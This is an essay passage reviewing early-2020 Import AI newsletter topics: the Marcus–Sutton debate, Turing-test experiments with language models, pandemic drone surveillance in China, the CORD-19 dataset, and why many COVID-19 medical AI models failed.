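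Marcus thought that curve fitting would never be reliable in such open-ended settings. He called existing systems' intelligence "pointillistic", meaning that they handle many cases but fail unpredictably on others that look much the same. His examples were two answers from GPT-2 that were wrong but of the right kind, a place and a number. GPT-2 gave "at my mom's house" as the location of clothes that had been dropped off at the dry cleaners and not yet picked up. It gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after starting with six, losing two and gaining three.

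He was arguing against a widely read essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* held that general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, and that seventy years of AI research had proved it. Marcus replied that Sutton's evidence came from closed problems such as Go and speech recognition. As Clark summarised the paper in issue 187, Marcus wanted researchers to supply four missing ingredients:

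- symbol manipulation, or operations on variables, such as y = x + 2, which hold for every number whether or not the program has met it before;
- encoded knowledge, so that a system starts with some grasp of time, space and causality instead of a blank slate;
- reasoning, which would let a system draw conclusions that go beyond the particular text or pixels in front of it;
- cognitive models, or internal records of things and their properties that a system updates as events happen, as a video game keeps track of each character's position.

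He proposed keeping deep learning but combining it with other methods, and pointed out that successful hybrids already existed. When OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube, for example, a conventional algorithm worked out the solution and the neural network only controlled the fingers.

Clark welcomed the paper as a challenge to the dominant account of progress, but he disagreed with Marcus about having people build in background knowledge. He suggested that a network might acquire this knowledge by training on a very large amount of data, and could then learn a particular task from a smaller set of examples. He admitted that this only "kind of" worked so far. He also noted that much of Marcus's case rested on individual failures, and asked for a large, structured set of tests. Marcus had also called for new benchmarks.

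Clark's guess described the next few years well. Google built LaMDA this way, training it first on a huge amount of general text and then on a small set of labelled examples. Marcus had predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", but within months GPT-3 could do most three-digit additions with no symbolic machinery added, so simple sums like the one about the frogs were no longer a good example. Marcus was partly right about hybrids, though. LaMDA's developers gave it a calculator, which is a symbol-manipulating program, because a larger network alone did not make its answers reliable enough.

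### Can people tell the difference?

The most direct test of Clark's question is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine that both try to seem human, then decides which is which. If judges do no better than chance, the machine passes. In Google's test of Meena, by contrast, raters knew they were talking to a chatbot and scored each reply separately.

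Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the experiment with 126 UC San Diego students and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes. Some of the language models received brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with some background information. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. To check whether the judges could spot a weak opponent, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple handwritten rules.

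In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the same researchers added a second experiment with 15-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

| Machine | 5 minutes (1,023 games) | 15 minutes (396 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
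| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

In the shorter test, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three-quarters of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 did about as well as the people it competed with, although the students were harder to fool than the online participants. So the answer to Clark's question is yes, at least for typed conversations of up to 15 minutes. These systems learned from text and from feedback on their answers, and nobody wrote rules for their side of the conversation.

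People did write the persona, and GPT-4.5's share fell by half without it. That effect is much larger than the effect of Meena's handwritten rule. It also differs in kind, because the persona is a description in ordinary English and the model worked out every reply from it. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as suggesting that the models can appear human but are less able to figure out for themselves how to do so.

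Turing had separately predicted that by about 2000 a judge would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark, an error that *Who are you?* (2026) corrects. By that looser standard, even GPT-4.5 without a persona would have passed, since judges identified it correctly 64% of the time.

Experiments in other settings give similar results. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and recognised the models only 60% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants asked to tell real group discussions from generated ones picked the real ones 61% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed a three-party test in Finland, but treats the pass as less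 important than learning which signs of humanness the judges had relied on.

Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges explained their verdicts mostly by the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. Judges were more often right when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something, which means too much knowledge can reveal a machine.

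Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what passing the Turing test shows. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes some people who take a pass as a sign of thinking, others who accept the pass but deny the thinking, and others who deny that language models have passed. Jones and Bergen argue that surface tricks cannot explain the whole result, because a machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it is compared with. Yet GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, which has no knowledge of the world and can only rearrange what people type. A test that fails to distinguish the two is a poor measure of understanding. Clark's structured set of questions would distinguish them easily, although a model can also do well on a fixed set if the answers were in its training data.

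## How COVID-19 entered the newsletter

The coronavirus first appeared in Import AI on February 3, as the second item in the issue that opened with Meena. Clark reported that Chinese officials were flying drones over affected areas to watch people and talk to them. He quoted Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, on a town in Chengdu where an official saw people playing mah-jong outdoors and told them through the drone to stop. Clark thought this use was good for society because it could slow the virus, but he could also imagine "chilling" uses. He asked whether the outbreak might make a certain kind of drone surveillance normal in China.

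The next four issues, from February 10 to March 2, had nothing on the virus. Italy had begun closing off towns in Lombardy by February 24, when Clark wrote about software that detects ice on Swiss lakes. He returned to the virus by March 17, six days after the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic. Issue 189 covered AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. On March 5, DeepMind had published predictions for several of the virus's little-studied proteins, hoping to give biologists a head start while laboratories determined the actual shapes.

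Issue 190, on March 23, had the most pandemic coverage. Clark opened it with CORD-19, a new collection of coronavirus papers, and asked AI researchers to help make it searchable. An item about drones that dodge basketballs began with a game "in a post-pandemic world". The issue closed with "How It Looks And How It Will Be", a story set on Earth in March 2020 that describes the pandemic as a machine connected to countless sensors might record it. In the story, people ask search engines about death rates, pollution falls, financial analysts turn the market crash into a drinking game, and sheep and cows take over the roads.

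AI hardly appears in the story after the opening lines. Much of it describes people teaching each other skills, giving money to strangers and planning what they will do afterwards. Clark compared their kindness to the virus because both were mostly invisible and multiplied. Where he usually listed technical inspirations, he wrote "You. You. You." and told readers to stay safe.

The following issue returned to normal, with items on a translation benchmark, chip design and the compression prize, and a story about a talking grave. By July, the pandemic was affecting how Clark wrote the newsletter more than its content. In *Import AI 204*, Clark (2020) apologised for a short issue and said the pandemic had left him with less time, even without commuting.

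### Omni-use and the drone in Chengdu

Clark called the drone story a neat illustration of "omni-use" technology, which can serve many ends, good and bad, with little change. The older term, "dual-use", refers in export control to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can make parts for cars or missiles. Biologists also use it for research that could either cure a disease or help someone spread one. In each case a regulator must distinguish two kinds of use, and can try to control sales or publication on that basis. An omni-use technology has too many uses for this to work well, and the seller often cannot know which one the buyer has in mind.

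Clark had used the word "omni-use" before the pandemic. In *Import AI #99*, he applied it to software for recognising fraudulent web addresses, because the same techniques could generate them. "Dual-use" would have been enough for one defensive use and one criminal use. "Omni-use" fits drones better, because the same machine can film a wedding, inspect a roof, enforce a quarantine or follow a protester home. Clark had already called drones "an omni-use platform" in *Import AI 151*.

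Issue 190 raised the older worry about military use with a story on drones that dodge moving objects. Researchers at the University of Zurich had fitted the drones with event cameras, which register changes in brightness at each point instead of taking whole pictures. This cut the drones' reaction time from tens of milliseconds to 3.5 milliseconds. A ball moving at ten metres per second, the fastest the drones could handle, travels 3.5 centimetres in that time. Clark complained that the researchers had not discussed why an army might want this.

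The idea fits the Chengdu drone, which had a camera, a loudspeaker and a radio link, none of them specific to a virus. An official who wanted to break up a demonstration would only have to say something different into the microphone. Unlike a machine that only tested for the virus, the drone would still be useful after the epidemic, and keeping it would cost almost nothing.

But the drone in the story had no significant AI. An official watched the screen, recognised a mah-jong game and did the talking, so each drone needed somebody's full attention. Automatic recognition would remove that limit, but in February 2020 it was working badly. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) reported that near-universal mask-wearing had "essentially destroyed" China's facial recognition system, in a country expected to have more than 600 million such cameras by the end of the year. But in March the Beijing company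 Hanwang said it could identify about 95% of people wearing masks.

Building a detector for the masks themselves was even easier. In *Import AI 231*, Clark (2021) described a mask detector for construction sites that American researchers had made by adapting an existing network using fewer than 2,000 pictures. He presented it as a sign of how easy it had become to "homebrew surveillance tech".

Rules matter at least as much as hardware in determining whether an emergency power ends. It is more likely to end if it expires unless renewed, if police may not use the data for anything else, and if someone outside the agency can check that officials have deleted the records. A spoken warning leaves little record unless someone keeps the video. Phone tracking creates a database, so it is a harder test of whether a government will give up what it gained.

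VentureBeat's *AI Weekly coronavirus facial recognition and the future of privacy* described how the Chinese government used the payment and messaging apps Alipay and WeChat to track movement, and put thermal sensors and facial recognition in drones and helmets. It was unclear how much the facial recognition helped. A co-author of a WHO study credited old-fashioned distancing and quarantine, which neighbourhood officials carried out with help from AI and data.

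The phone system gave each resident a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could bar them from trains and buildings. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou used the system for something other than disease control, turning the codes of 1,317 bank customers red when many of them were trying to recover frozen savings. The city later punished five officials. In December 2022, as China abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls, the government closed the national travel-tracking service and the phone companies promised to delete its data. Provinces then shut or cut back their health codes.

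Loudspeaker drones were still in use during Shanghai's lockdown in April 2022, and the cameras stayed up after the pandemic. So the government withdrew the most visible part of the tracking and kept much of the equipment. Outsiders cannot easily confirm the deletions. Nor can they easily tell how much of the remaining surveillance is due to the pandemic, because construction of the huge camera network began earlier. Clark's question still has only a partial answer. People got used to the drones as an emergency measure, but that does not establish that the emergency caused their wider use.

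### CORD-19

Working on the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset was a more obvious job for AI researchers. The Allen Institute for AI, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Microsoft, the National Library of Medicine and Georgetown University assembled it at the request of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. CSET, Georgetown's centre for technology policy, coordinated the release on March 16. Clark covered the dataset a week later, when it had 29,000 articles, and wrote only "Hopefully obvious!" under "Why this matters".

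At 15 minutes an article, one person would need more than three and a half years of full-time work to read the collection. Most scientific papers are PDFs, in which programs cannot easily distinguish paragraphs from captions, so the builders converted the papers they could obtain in full into a standard format that separated titles, abstracts, paragraphs and references. They added publication details for the rest.

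Kaggle, Google's website for data science contests, then posted broad questions as tasks, such as what researchers knew about incubation or about risk factors. A typical tool searched the collection for passages likely to help, ranked them, and pulled out the relevant sentences or numbers. Language models were useful for ranking because they could match a question about how long symptoms take to appear with a passage on the "incubation period", even if the two shared no words. The reader still had to judge the quality of the study.

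Researchers responded quickly, and CSET soon reported that they were submitting findings. The collection also kept growing. The title of Vanian (2020), *How A.I. may make sense of 50,000 coronavirus research papers*, gives its size in late April. The Allen Institute published the last version in June 2022, with more than a million papers, about 370,000 of them in full text.

*CORD-19: The COVID-19 Open Research Dataset* (Wang, Lo and colleagues, 2020) reported that more than 500 teams took part in the first Kaggle round. The medical experts who reviewed the entries said the most useful output was tables that summarised the articles, with one row per study and columns for details such as the number of patients and the size of an effect. Kaggle therefore made filling in such tables the task of the second round. The programs saved reading time, but people with medical knowledge still had to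 choose the columns and correct the mistakes.

The US standards agency NIST also used the dataset to test search engines in a competition called TREC-COVID, in which assessors judged whether the retrieved articles answered questions about the virus. One of the best automatic systems in the first round used search methods from the 1960s. Neural networks did better in later rounds, once their developers could learn from the judgements made in earlier rounds.

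Many tools came out of this work. The podcast AI with AI (2020) mentioned one of them, CoViz, which the Allen Institute added to display connections in the literature as a graph. CORD-19 succeeded as a shared resource for text-mining research, but its effect on the pandemic is much less certain. Download counts and search scores do not measure whether doctors treated patients better as a result, and there is little evidence on whether they did.

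### The doubts of March 2020

Some journalists were less hopeful from the start. On March 12, Will Douglas Heaven published *AI could help with the next pandemic—but not with this one* in MIT Technology Review. He found that claims about AI for prediction, diagnosis and treatment exceeded the results. There was too little good data to train on, signs of infection might appear in scans too late for early diagnosis, and a new drug would need long trials however quickly a computer designed it. Heaven thought AI could do more in a later epidemic if governments and hospitals shared more data, which would require people to give up some privacy.

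The case for prediction rested largely on BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software had picked up reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. The Batch's *AI Versus Coronavirus, Quantum Neural Networks, Workers Prepare for Job Losses* noted that at least one Chinese doctor had raised concerns in a WeChat group before the AI monitors sent their alerts, and warned against "wildly inflated expectations". In April, *Artificial Intelligence against COVID-19* (2020), a discussion paper from the IZA labour economics institute in Bonn, considered six possible uses, from early warnings to social control, and concluded that AI had not yet had much impact.

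Forecasters mostly preferred older methods as well. In the standard SIR model, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, at rates that depend on how often they meet and how long they stay infectious. If each case infects 2.5 others, one case leads to about 98 new ones in the fifth round of infection. If people halve their contacts, that number falls to about three. An epidemiologist can calculate this effect for a lockdown that has never been tried, because the equations describe how contact spreads the disease.

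A network that learns only from past data has no such advantage. Kahn (2020), in *The pandemic is fast-tracking the adoption of smarter, stronger A.I*, described the same difficulty for businesses, whose systems had learned from data that no longer resembled the present. This supported Marcus's view that systems should start with some knowledge of causes.

### How the medical models failed

The most impressive figures came from diagnosis. On March 23, the day of Clark's CORD-19 item, the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *AI-assisted CT imaging analysis for COVID-19 screening* (2020) summarised a system that a Chinese team had built and deployed in four weeks. In the test data, the system caught 97% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 92% of the others (its specificity).

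Even if those figures held up, the system's value would depend on how common COVID-19 was among the people scanned. If half of them had it, about 92% of the people the system flagged would be infected. If only one in 100 had it, the system would flag about ten infected people and 79 uninfected ones for every 1,000 scanned, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false.

The figures were often unreliable. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed such models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they first published in the BMJ, a British medical journal, in April 2020 and kept updating. They checked how each team had chosen its patients, what it had measured and how it had tested the result. The first version covered 27 studies and 31 models. According to AI with AI, every study had a high risk of bias and the reported performance was probably optimistic.

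The final update covered 606 evaluations of models that predicted who would catch the disease or how it would develop. Although researchers had more time and data by then, Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of the evaluations at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and only 29 at low risk. The usual faults were too few patients and poor testing.

They also compared the models' C index, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to, for example, a patient who later dies than to one who survives. Guessing scores 0.5. Among the sounder studies, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 on their developers' data. Existing models scored between 0.56 and 0.78 when researchers tested them on other patients.

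Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) looked only at papers on X-rays and CT scans in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They found 2,212 from January to early October 2020, kept 415 after a first screening, and judged 62 good enough in their methods and reporting to review in detail. None of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use.

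One mistake they found was that several teams took their COVID-19 scans from adults and their comparison scans from a public collection of children aged one to five. A network can separate the two groups almost perfectly by telling adults from children, without learning anything about the virus. It still scores very well in testing because the test images have the same flaw. Marcus's network trained only on even numbers went wrong in the same way.

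### What worked better

Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) developed one of the more successful tools, a simple score called the 4C Mortality Score, from the records of about 35,000 patients in British hospitals and tested it on 22,000 more. A doctor adds up points for eight factors, including age, breathing rate and blood oxygen. In the test group, 1% of patients who scored three or less died, compared with 62% of those who scored 15 or more. The researchers had far more patients than most teams and chose measurements that hospitals already took.

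In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only some of its arriving travellers for COVID-19, so it used a machine learning system called Eva to estimate from recent results which groups were most likely to carry the virus. Eva also sent some tests to groups it knew little about, in case its estimates were out of date. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues estimated in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (2021) that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. Because new results came in every day, Eva did not have to rely on data from before the pandemic.

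The clearest exception to Heaven's title came from text mining and was already public when he wrote. In the first week of February, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. They had searched the company's large graph of medical relationships, some of which machine learning had extracted from papers, and used their own judgement to narrow down the candidates. The next four issues of Import AI had no item on this.

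Baricitinib was an existing drug, so doctors could test it in patients quickly. In RECOVERY, a British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients, about 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not. It took large human trials to establish this modest benefit.

Later assessments are more hopeful. In *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues (2025) expect AI to improve forecasts and help scientists predict the effects of viral mutations. They see more promise in models trained on protein sequences, similar to the ProGen system Clark covered in issue 189, than in general-purpose models that predict how fast a disease will spread, which they expect to improve less on existing methods. They also want developers to combine AI with epidemiological models, and governments to improve routine data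 collection, because better AI models cannot make up for unrecorded cases.
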